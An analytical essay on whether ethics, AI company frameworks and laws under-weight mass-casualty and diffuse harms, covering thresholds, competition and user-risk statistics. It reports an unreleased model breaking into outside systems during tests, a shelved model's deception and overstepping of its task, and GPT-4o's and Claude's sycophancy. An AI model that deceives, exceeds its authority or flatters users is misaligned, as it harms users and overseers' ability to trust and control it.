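Many people think an institution should sometimes favour the identified person, even if it could save more lives another way. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen named this conviction the rule of rescue, the sense that we must save a particular person in mortal danger if we can, with little regard to cost. Oregon's health officials encountered it in 1990, when they ranked treatments for the state's public health programme mainly by cost-effectiveness. Their first list placed tooth capping above surgery for appendicitis because capping was so cheap. After an outcry, they abandoned that method and drew up a new list.

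The best moral argument for rescue is that the risk is concentrated on one person. Imagine that Alice is trapped in a mine and will certainly die without help. The money for her rescue could instead remove a one-in-100,000 risk of death from each of a million people, which would prevent ten deaths on average. If morality requires us to compare individuals' claims one at a time, Alice's is by far the strongest, because each of the million faces only a tiny risk. The philosopher Johann Frick developed this kind of argument in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), but he did not claim that it settles every case.

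Critics reply that about ten of the million will die, and each of them will lose as much as Alice. Nobody knows yet who they are, but our ignorance doesn't make their deaths any less bad. Another argument appeals to self-interest. Suppose Alice is one of the million, and nobody yet knows who will enter the mine. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of being saved by a rescue and a ten-in-a-million chance of being saved by prevention, so everyone would choose prevention. A defender of rescue can answer that Alice has already lost that gamble, and that we can't justify her death to her by pointing out that the gamble was once a good bet.

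Even if the argument succeeds, it supports helping people at high risk whether or not anyone knows their names. An unidentified miner behind the same rockfall has as strong a claim as Alice. The argument could justify a costly rescue of Jessica McClure from the well, but not larger gifts to Rokia than to other children who are just as hungry.

Rescue may also have a social benefit, because people feel safer in a society that does not abandon anyone. An agency that counts this benefit should also count the people who die because the money was spent on the rescue. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on which treatments to fund, declined to adopt a rule of rescue in 2008 because its officials decided that the unnamed patients who would lose treatment deserved equal consideration.

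### What law can do when feeling fails

Slovic concludes that people cannot rely on their feelings to make them act against mass killing, and must create laws and institutions that compel a response. In the chapter he wrote with Zionts and others, he suggests that governments could agree in advance that ten deaths in an emerging atrocity would trigger a United Nations investigation, and that 100 would give the investigators further powers. National laws could impose sanctions or increase aid automatically, and perhaps require a large majority to stop these measures. Officials would then have to respond before the death toll became too large to grasp emotionally.

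Other proposals would only require governments to deliberate. A treaty could require each state to publish a plan for responding to a genocide, including the costs and benefits of different kinds of intervention, and to regularly justify any failure to act. These requirements are modeled on environmental impact statements and American cost-benefit analysis. Slovic and colleagues admit that people dispute whether impact statements change decisions. They also warn that cost-benefit analysis began as a tool for reducing regulation, and that it helps only if officials use it without that bias. EPA's turbine analysis supports the warning, because officials completed the procedure but left out the deaths.

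Any rule that depends on a number needs someone to produce that number. In 2005, estimates of the death toll in Darfur ranged from 60,000 to 400,000. Even the lowest estimate would have met a trigger set at 100 deaths, but a government that is killing its citizens can keep investigators away while the toll is still low. A threshold also leaves out every harm below it, which matters for the AI laws that define a catastrophe by the number of deaths.

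Counting deaths achieves little if nobody has a duty to act on the count. In April 1994, the UN Security Council cut its force in Rwanda from 2,500 peacekeepers to 270. About a week later, with some 200,000 people already dead, the secretary-general asked it to send a large force. Reinforcements were only starting to arrive in mid-July, after the killing had ended. The force's commander believed that sending 5,500 more troops promptly could have saved tens of thousands of people. Every state on the council could hope that another would send the troops. Slovic and colleagues therefore support the doctrine of a responsibility to protect, which would turn a state's right to intervene into a duty once the council has authorised action. They would also give regional organisations more freedom to act without waiting for the council.

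A legal duty can fail if the people it binds decide when it applies. The United Nations adopted the Genocide Convention in 1948, and its members promised to prevent and punish genocide. The United States took 40 years to ratify it, in a weakened form, after Senator William Proxmire had made 3,211 speeches in its favour. The United States first had a chance to use the treaty when Iraq was destroying its rural Kurdish population. Slovic reports that the Reagan administration sided with Saddam Hussein instead, for commercial and political reasons. The convention left each government to judge whether a genocide was taking place and what to do about it, so the interests that had discouraged action before the treaty could still prevent it.

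## Do AI safety rules under-weight disasters that would kill many people?

Slovic's remedy for numbing is to decide in advance which harms demand a response, and AI companies and lawmakers have begun to do this. Several leading developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a set threshold. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws covering the most capable models. If compassion fade affected these companies and lawmakers as it does donors, they would write rules that gave the least attention to the largest disasters. If only psychophysical numbing affected them, they would still give larger disasters more attention than smaller ones, but that attention would grow much more slowly than the number of victims.

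### Where the rules draw the line

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In a footnote, OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks receive "attention commensurate with their magnitude", which is close to a promise to avoid psychic numbing.

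OpenAI also has a separate document for complying with the law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets a much lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Those figures come from SB 53, which California's governor signed in September 2025. The text of the law, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts serious injuries as well as deaths. The law's definition covers only certain kinds of incident, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon.

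Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to harm at a "severe" scale without giving a number. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 victims, and amendments later agreed with the governor made it similar to California's law. The EU AI Act sets no minimum number of victims for "systemic risk". A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with that part of the act.

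| Rule | People harmed | Money |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | More than 50 killed in one incident | $1 billion |
| Anthropic, 2023 policy | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 framework | "Severe" harm, no number | No figure |
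| California, SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Harm that can spread at scale, no number | No figure |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | One killed or seriously harmed | Serious harm to property |

Most of this table shows the opposite of what compassion fade predicts, because these companies and states take special precautions only when dozens or thousands of lives are at stake.

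The last row of the table covers reporting after the event. The EU code of practice gives a company ten days to report a death that its model may have caused. SB 53 similarly requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model that kills or injures even one person. Harm to one person can therefore be enough to require a report, although the duty to prevent harm tends to begin only with a large number of victims.

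The exact numbers are partly the result of bargaining. When the California State Assembly analysed an early version of SB 53, the threshold was more than 100 people, but by a later Assembly analysis it was more than 50. Neither figure comes from a formula for the value of a life, though the lower one brings more disasters under the law.

The money thresholds give a rough check on how the rules weigh lives against property. The US Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, so $1 billion equals about 70 deaths, close to California's threshold of 50. If "thousands" in OpenAI's framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, one death corresponds to $100 million of damage, about seven times the government's figure. This comparison is loose because thresholds are not prices, but it gives no sign that OpenAI has set its threshold for deaths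 unusually high relative to its threshold for damage.

### What a threshold does to the harms around it

Under California's SB 53, an incident is a catastrophic risk if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property. OpenAI's own framework sets a higher threshold for severe harm, which an attack that killed 500 people would not meet.

The single-incident requirement matters even more. Suppose criminals use a model to plan 1,000 separate poisonings that each kill 40 people. The 40,000 deaths would be 800 times California's threshold, but no single poisoning would reach it. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but it would be harder to do so for poisonings by unconnected criminals in different cities.

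A threshold can also lead a company to prioritize the risk with fewer expected deaths. Suppose one hazard has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000 people, an expected 10 deaths a year, while another causes 30 accidents a year that kill two people each, or 60 deaths. A company that followed only the catastrophe rules would work on the first hazard and ignore the second. This also under-weights harm to many people, but here the harm is spread across small incidents.

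There are still good reasons for a threshold. Nobody can test for every way a model might hurt someone, and companies have other policies for lesser harms. OpenAI says in its footnote that its wider safety work covers many risks below the threshold. Safeguards against mass-casualty attacks also protect people from smaller ones. OpenAI's "High" level for biology applies to a model that can help someone with basic training create a known biological or chemical threat, and blocking that help would prevent an attack that killed 30 people as well as one that killed 3,000.

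California's SB 53 excludes some risks no matter how many people they could kill. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, the law leaves out risks from information that is already public, lawful activity by the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

Above its threshold, SB 53 also gives a developer the same duties whether its model might kill 51 people or 51 million. These are mostly duties to publish. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, a company must describe how it approaches catastrophic risks and release its assessments of each model. This resembles psychic numbing, in which total concern stays level as the number of victims grows, but emotion is an unlikely cause. Legislators have reason to prefer a single threshold to a sliding scale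 because it is easier for companies to follow and for courts to enforce.

OpenAI's framework becomes stricter as the danger grows. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, and the company must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. In biology, Critical means that a model could help an expert develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known agents, or could make a biological threat without human help. The company says the spread of such an ability could cause millions of deaths. Nobody can say whether the rules tighten in proportion to the harm, because halting work and adding safeguards have no common unit.

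Unlike Dutch safety rules for hazardous sites, neither SB 53 nor OpenAI's framework sets an acceptable probability of disaster. SB 53 applies to a "foreseeable and material risk", and OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Suppose two companies each build a model that could kill a million people. The first model has a one in 1,000 chance of doing so each year, and the second has a one in a million chance. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year from the first and one from the second, yet both companies could describe their risk as sufficiently small. Without a set probability, outsiders can see that a company takes mass death seriously but cannot check whether it gives each expected death the same weight.

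Thresholds based on deaths and dollars also miss some large harms. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, a July 2026 forum post by jonleighton and david-veldran, argues that people who work on AI policy have largely overlooked intense suffering on a large scale. A system of surveillance and punishment that made millions of people miserable without killing or injuring them could fall outside every numerical threshold in the table.

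### Do companies act on what they have written?

During internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, one of OpenAI's unreleased models got into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At about the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking under the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both events as signs of growing risk.

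The company then gave up some time and computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they stop the process that set it off.

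On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating. Its *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI decided that the rating called for stronger safeguards, and prepared the model for release with them. The rating did not end the project because the framework required a halt only until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI, which wants to sell the model, also judges whether those safeguards are adequate.

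Later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company found high levels of deception and that the model tended to go beyond its task without checking back for instructions. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than the previous model on two tests, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done.

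OpenAI's staff held back the model because of test results, although nobody had died and there was no victim to name or photograph. Organisations can therefore act on AI risk before a tragedy occurs, even when the evidence is about as dry as the statistics that drew so little money in the original Rokia experiment.

The decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI gives proportional weight to mass death. OpenAI never published an estimate of how many people the model might harm. Deception worries safety researchers because a model that hides its actions could evade human control, but a deceptive model is also a bad product, because a business that lets a model handle its email and money wants a truthful account of what it did. OpenAI may have been protecting customers, its reputation and the wider world at the same time.

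The timing also matters, because the announcement came only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that it came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, while companies faced new pressure over the abuse of their models. OpenAI also lost little by the delay, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

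People also disagree about how much the written rules shape OpenAI's work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 the company disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. In August, the company announced that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dates from 2023, because its models were reaching the thresholds. It said the new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The new text should show whether OpenAI is applying what it has learned or loosening the rules just as they were starting to limit it.

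In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep ahead of their abilities. In February 2026, it withdrew its commitments to pause unilaterally. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and relies more on published risk reports. The possible disasters were as large as before, and Anthropic's leaders kept warning about them in public.

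### Competition as the rival explanation

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors raced ahead. A company's directors could accept this argument without any psychic numbing, even if they valued every life equally. Suppose five companies each run a one-in-1,000 chance a year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, so that each adds 1,000 expected deaths a year. If one company stops and the others carry on as before, it prevents 1,000 expected deaths a year. But if its customers, investors and researchers move to the other four, and their combined risk rises by about as much, it prevents almost none and loses its business.

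The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to keep selling its products. A developer can always say that someone less careful would take its place, and outsiders can't observe what would have happened if it had stopped. Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence about its motives, but it shows that fear of falling behind could produce the neglect we would expect from psychic numbing, even among people who talk about mass death every day.

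OpenAI had allowed for the same pressure in 2025. Its framework lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. The conditions seem sensible, but several companies could each relax their safeguards a little in response to the others, and each could truthfully say that its own change had added almost no risk.

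If companies under-weight disasters because large numbers leave them unmoved, we would expect their leaders to resist costly precautions even when every rival has to take the same ones. If competition is the reason, we would expect them to accept costs that fall on everyone. OpenAI's recent statements fit the competition explanation better. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a post in which the company argues that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground, and proposes that all developers show their safeguards work before going past agreed limits. In a separate policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate international agreement on when development should slow or stop.

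Companies risk little by supporting a rule that does not yet exist, and the proposal leaves open both the exact limit and how a company would pass the check. A better test would be whether companies still back the rule once a legislature has drafted it and their own next model would fail the check. Competition also cannot explain every decision so far, since it should have pushed OpenAI to release GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company held the model back.

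### How the public responds to warnings of catastrophe

Companies and lawmakers also depend on public support, so numbing among voters could weaken the rules even if the people who write them are unaffected. *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, published in 2019 by the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, reports a set of studies with 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes from a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The researchers asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

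Parfit thought that the step to extinction was much the greater, because it would also prevent all future generations. In the basic version of the question, only about a quarter of participants agreed with him. The majority's answer could reflect numbing to the last 1.6 billion deaths, but someone who gives every living person equal weight would also find the loss of the first 6.4 billion the greater step. The square-root curve leads to the same answer, because the last fifth of humanity accounts for about 11 per cent of the total loss instead of 20 per cent. The question therefore measures whether people think about those who have not yet been born, and doesn't distinguish numbing from proportional weighting.

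More people judged extinction uniquely bad when the researchers drew their attention to the future. About half did when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise have had a very good future. The share also rose to nearly half when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. Participants seem to have focused on the immediate deaths until something reminded them of the future. AI laws also leave out the lost future: SB 53's threshold of 50 victims covers extinction, but nothing in the law distinguishes it from the collapse of a building.

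Campaigners want to know whether warnings of catastrophe lead people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that they mostly do not. They tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants picked the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk, the danger of human extinction or a similar permanent disaster, did worst overall.

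The ranking does not follow the number of victims. Job losses from AI could affect millions of people, and messages about them ranked highest. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which could kill millions, did moderately well. If people became less interested as the number of victims grew, both topics should have ranked lower. Messages about mental health, a concern much closer to ordinary life, did poorly, although one badly received message accounts for much of that.

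Trippenbach and colleagues offer explanations other than psychic numbing for the weakness of extinction messages. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be, and struggle to connect an unprecedented event to their own lives. The researchers also cite surveys in which both experts and the public thought catastrophe unlikely, which may be the simplest explanation. Someone who thinks a disaster is very unlikely can value every life equally and still care more about her job than about the disaster.

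The study also measured which messages people preferred, not whether they would act on them by, for example, signing a petition or writing to a politician. People who prefer a message about children may still be moved by a warning of catastrophe when they see it alone. Most of the researchers work for campaign and policy groups that want to mobilise the public, so they have a professional interest in finding a better message. Their results are a useful guide to which themes Americans found compelling in October 2025, but they can't establish that warnings of catastrophe fail.

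### Do large numbers draw attention from present harms?

Some critics think AI policy suffers from the opposite of numbing. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) object to "imagined catastrophes with large hypothetical numbers". They argue that multiplying even a small probability by all the people who might ever live gives a result that outweighs every present injustice, and that this calculation obscures how little anyone knows about the probability. They do not deny that long-term risks exist.

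A serious objection to the proportional standard is that it depends on probabilities that are hard to estimate. A 1 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Using the larger figure can make almost any other problem look trivial, and there is no record of past AI disasters to help anyone choose between the two. Loi and colleagues point out that surveys of experts give personal judgements, not frequencies like those for car accidents.

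Leaving a disaster out of the calculation treats its probability as zero, which is also a guess. Regulators can act even when estimates vary widely, for example by putting more effort into precautions that are cheap or that would be worthwhile even if the lowest estimate were right. The rules in force also rest on much less ambitious claims than the philosophy that AlgorithmWatch criticises. SB 53 sets its threshold at 50 victims and does not count future generations.

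*Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, provides the best evidence on whether warnings of extinction distract the public. It reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI that warned of catastrophe, described present harms such as bias, or emphasised benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

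This is good evidence against a distraction effect on opinion, but it addresses only part of AlgorithmWatch's complaint. Although people can rate two problems as very serious, legislatures with limited time and foundations with limited budgets may still have to choose between them. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed to AI safety research. To show that this money came at the expense of work on AI's present harms, they would need evidence that the foundation would otherwise have funded that work, rather than something else such as malaria nets.

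They also suggest that companies like to discuss distant risks because doing so requires no sacrifice now. That was plausible in September 2025, but it has become less so since OpenAI paused a major training run and gave up a release date. Anthropic's withdrawal from its pause commitments suggests the company expected those promises to require sacrifices too.

AlgorithmWatch argues more convincingly that formal methods favour dangers with short, easily modelled causes. It is easier to model how an AI system could help a terrorist make a virus than how a slow loss of trust in elections could leave a country unable to cope with its next crisis, even if both eventually do as much damage. OpenAI tracks a danger most closely only if the company can measure it, it was not possible before advanced AI, and the harm would be immediate or beyond remedy. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework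 because the risks did not meet these criteria, though it kept other policies against political manipulation. The EU code of practice then required companies to assess harmful manipulation, so OpenAI included it in its legal compliance document. The company calls its approach there exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand.

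## How do AI companies weigh rare or small harms spread over many users?

Monitoring after release matters most for diffuse harm, which is small or rare for each user but large across all users. Suppose a chatbot's bad advice causes one extra death a year for every 10 million people who use it. With 800 million users, that would be 80 deaths a year. California's SB 53 would not treat them as a catastrophe, because they would not happen in a single incident.

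These deaths would also be hard to notice. Many of the people who died would have been ill or unhappy before they first used the chatbot, so their families might not connect it with the death, and a doctor who suspected a connection could rarely prove it. Researchers might eventually estimate how many deaths the chatbot had caused without being able to identify any of the victims, just as nobody can say which 40 of a town's 140 cancer patients a factory made ill.

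### "Extremely rare" or "over a million"

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives some of the most detailed figures on users at risk. It estimates how often ChatGPT conversations contained signs of a mental health emergency or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The last column below is the share of users multiplied by 800 million, the number of weekly ChatGPT users at the time.

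| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some users appear in more than one row, so adding up the rows would count them twice.

OpenAI published the percentages but not the counts, and described conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking as "extremely rare". News organisations calculated the counts. The technology site The Decoder gave both percentages and counts, while Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* (2025) put the count in its headline. Both descriptions are fair, since about one user in 670 showed signs of suicidal planning, which amounted to 1.2 million users.

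People are likely to react to the two descriptions differently. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, found that a psychiatric patient seemed much more dangerous when the risk of violence was given as "2 out of 10" instead of 20 per cent. They attributed this to the more frightening images that frequencies evoke. Clinicians in their research were also more likely to keep a patient in hospital after reading "20 out of 100 patients" than "20% likely", according to *Communicating Violence Risk*. The first wording lets readers picture 20 patients attacking someone.

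A headline about a million people leaves out the 800 million altogether, so it should cause more alarm than "0.15 per cent", although the clinicians were judging one patient and not the users of a product. But more alarm doesn't mean more accurate judgement. If psychophysical numbing applies here, a headline about 120,000 people would have caused nearly as much concern as one about 1.2 million.

Rates have the opposite problem, since the same 0.15 per cent means 12,000 people for a chatbot with 8 million users and 1.2 million people for one with 800 million. A rate is the right figure for comparing the safety of two models, but it doesn't show how large a problem is.

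The number of users affected can rise even while the rate falls. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 800 million that October. By August 2026 it had more than a billion users, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026). If the billion is also a weekly figure and the 0.15 per cent rate held throughout, the number of users showing signs of suicidal planning would have doubled from 750,000 to 1.5 million, and OpenAI would have had to halve the rate to keep that number level.

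### Did ChatGPT cause the distress?

OpenAI's figures count users who showed signs of distress, whatever the cause. Many people are suicidal for reasons unconnected with chatbots, and some of them will be among the users of a product that has hundreds of millions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a rough calculation of this kind in an interview that Fortune (2025) described. About 15,000 people a week die by suicide worldwide. If 10 per cent of them use ChatGPT, about 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and then killed themselves. "We probably didn't save their lives," he said. But the result would be the same if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and his calculation assumes that all 1,500 had told the chatbot how they felt.

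Distress can also lead people to use a chatbot. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that almost half of severely distressed adults who use generative AI turn to it for help. This makes OpenAI's research with the MIT Media Lab hard to interpret. In that research, people who used ChatGPT for longer each day tended to have worse outcomes, but the researchers warned that these correlations do not establish a cause. Lonely people may talk to a chatbot more, long conversations may make people lonelier, or both.

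ChatGPT harms its users to the extent that it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Some conversations probably help, so some users may be better off.

Detection errors add more uncertainty. OpenAI explains in a footnote that its system must accept some false alarms to find most of the people at risk. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test catches every case but also wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. Among a million people, the test will flag 100 sick people and about 1,000 healthy ones. False alarms could inflate OpenAI's percentages in the same way, while people who hide their distress would make them too low.

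A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. The 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning each week could add up to anywhere from 1.2 million a year, if they are always the same people, to about 62 million, if they are different people every week. These two extremes would call for different kinds of help.

Journalists have found far fewer cases than OpenAI's percentages imply. A *New York Times* investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI's estimate for possible psychosis or mania was equivalent to 560,000 people in a single week. ChatGPT may have done most of them no harm, or reporters may be able to find only a tiny fraction of those it hurt.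 To find out, someone would have to learn what happened to users after they closed the app.

### An update that users liked

A company can collect plenty of numbers about its users and still miss a harm, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI trained its models partly by reinforcement learning, using a set of reward signals to score their answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

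The new model was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the ratings and other changes probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before release, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving some users the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were also more likely to come back every day. But some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". The company had no release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh these testers' unease against the favourable results. It released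 the new version, and later called this "the wrong call".

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. Users complained at once, and some posted absurd examples, such as the chatbot's encouraging response to the idea of a "soggy cereal cafe". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded the model wasn't behaving as it should and had changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday, it began restoring an earlier version.

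Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's personality had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy before the release. If so, OpenAI knew more about the specific risk than its own account suggests.

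OpenAI let statistics from many users outweigh the impressions of a few testers. This is almost the reverse of the identifiable victim effect, in which one vivid case outweighs a large number. The statistics were a poor guide because they measured approval, and people can approve of an answer that harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions.

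A small A/B test is also much better at detecting a change in approval than a change in rare harm. If an update raised the share of users who like an answer from 50 to 52 per cent, a company would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change with about 10,000 users in each group. If the same update raised the share of users with signs of suicidal planning from 0.15 to 0.18 per cent, the company would need about 290,000 users in each group to have the same chance, even if it knew what to look for. Among 500 million users, that rise would mean 150,000 more people with such signs each week.

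The March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. They report that OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions. But the company promised to treat behavioural faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with that promise.

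### How to estimate the total

A company can estimate diffuse harm by multiplying the number of users by the rate of harm and its severity. The rate is the hardest to estimate because it combines how many users are at risk, how often the chatbot fails them, and how often a failure changes what happens. The table applies this method to extra deaths by suicide among ChatGPT users. The first two rows use the figures from October 2025. The next two rows are invented to show the method and do not estimate ChatGPT's real effect.

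| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 800 million | 800 million |
| Share with signs of suicidal planning | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of those who get a harmful reply | 1% | 10% |
| Chance that a harmful reply causes an extra death | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extra deaths a week | 1.2 | 120 |
| Extra deaths a year | about 60 | about 6,200 |

The US Department of Transportation values a life at $14.2 million, which would put the yearly harm at between about $900 million and $89 billion. A fuller estimate would include hospital stays, broken relationships and weeks of distress, each valued at less than a death. Small harms can also add up. If four days of flattery cost each of 500 million users the equivalent of ten cents in bad decisions, the total loss would be $50 million.

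The hundredfold range in deaths comes entirely from the two invented rows. Clinicians could narrow the first by reviewing a random sample of conversations, though the experts who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. OpenAI's test scores can't replace such a review, because the company chose unusually hard cases. GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 91 per cent of its test conversations about suicide and self-harm, but that doesn't mean it fails 9 per cent of suicidal users.

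The chance that a harmful reply causes a death is harder to estimate, because the evidence is outside the chat. A company could give a new safeguard to a randomly chosen half of its users first and, some weeks later, ask volunteers from both halves whether they had harmed themselves or needed emergency care. The difference between the groups would be an estimate of the safeguard's effect, and nobody would have to decide whether the chatbot caused the harm in any particular case.

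The calculation would also have to include good replies. Suppose one in every 10,000 of them prevents a death. ChatGPT would then prevent about 119 deaths a week in the low case and 108 in the high case. Overall, it would save many lives in the low case but cause slightly more deaths than it prevented in the high case. The lives saved wouldn't excuse the harmful replies. If OpenAI could prevent those replies without losing the good ones, all 120 weekly deaths in the high case would be avoidable.

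A safeguard that costs $100 million a year and halves the number of harmful replies would prevent about 31 deaths in the low case, a benefit valued at about $440 million. Even in that case, it would be worth adopting unless it also made the good replies worse.

### What companies published in 2026

Sharma and colleagues came close to such an estimate in January 2026. Their study, led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found that about 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. They calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of these. About 1 conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user, which would mean 300,000 a day.

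The 100 million is an assumed figure, so the result is not a count of the people Claude affected. The main measure is also the potential for harm rather than harm that occurred. The researchers found signs that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations. They think the true rate is probably higher, since someone who later regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

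Later that year, Anthropic used both rates and counts to set a priority. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of them. The rate was highest for spirituality, at 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for relationships. But Anthropic chose to work on relationships because they produced the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

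Relationships made up 12 per cent of the 38,000 conversations. About 1,100 conversations contained sycophantic relationship advice, a third of the sycophantic total. A company that looked only at rates would have started with spirituality, where the rate was highest. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor when discussing relationships, though the company could not say how much of the improvement came from the new training.

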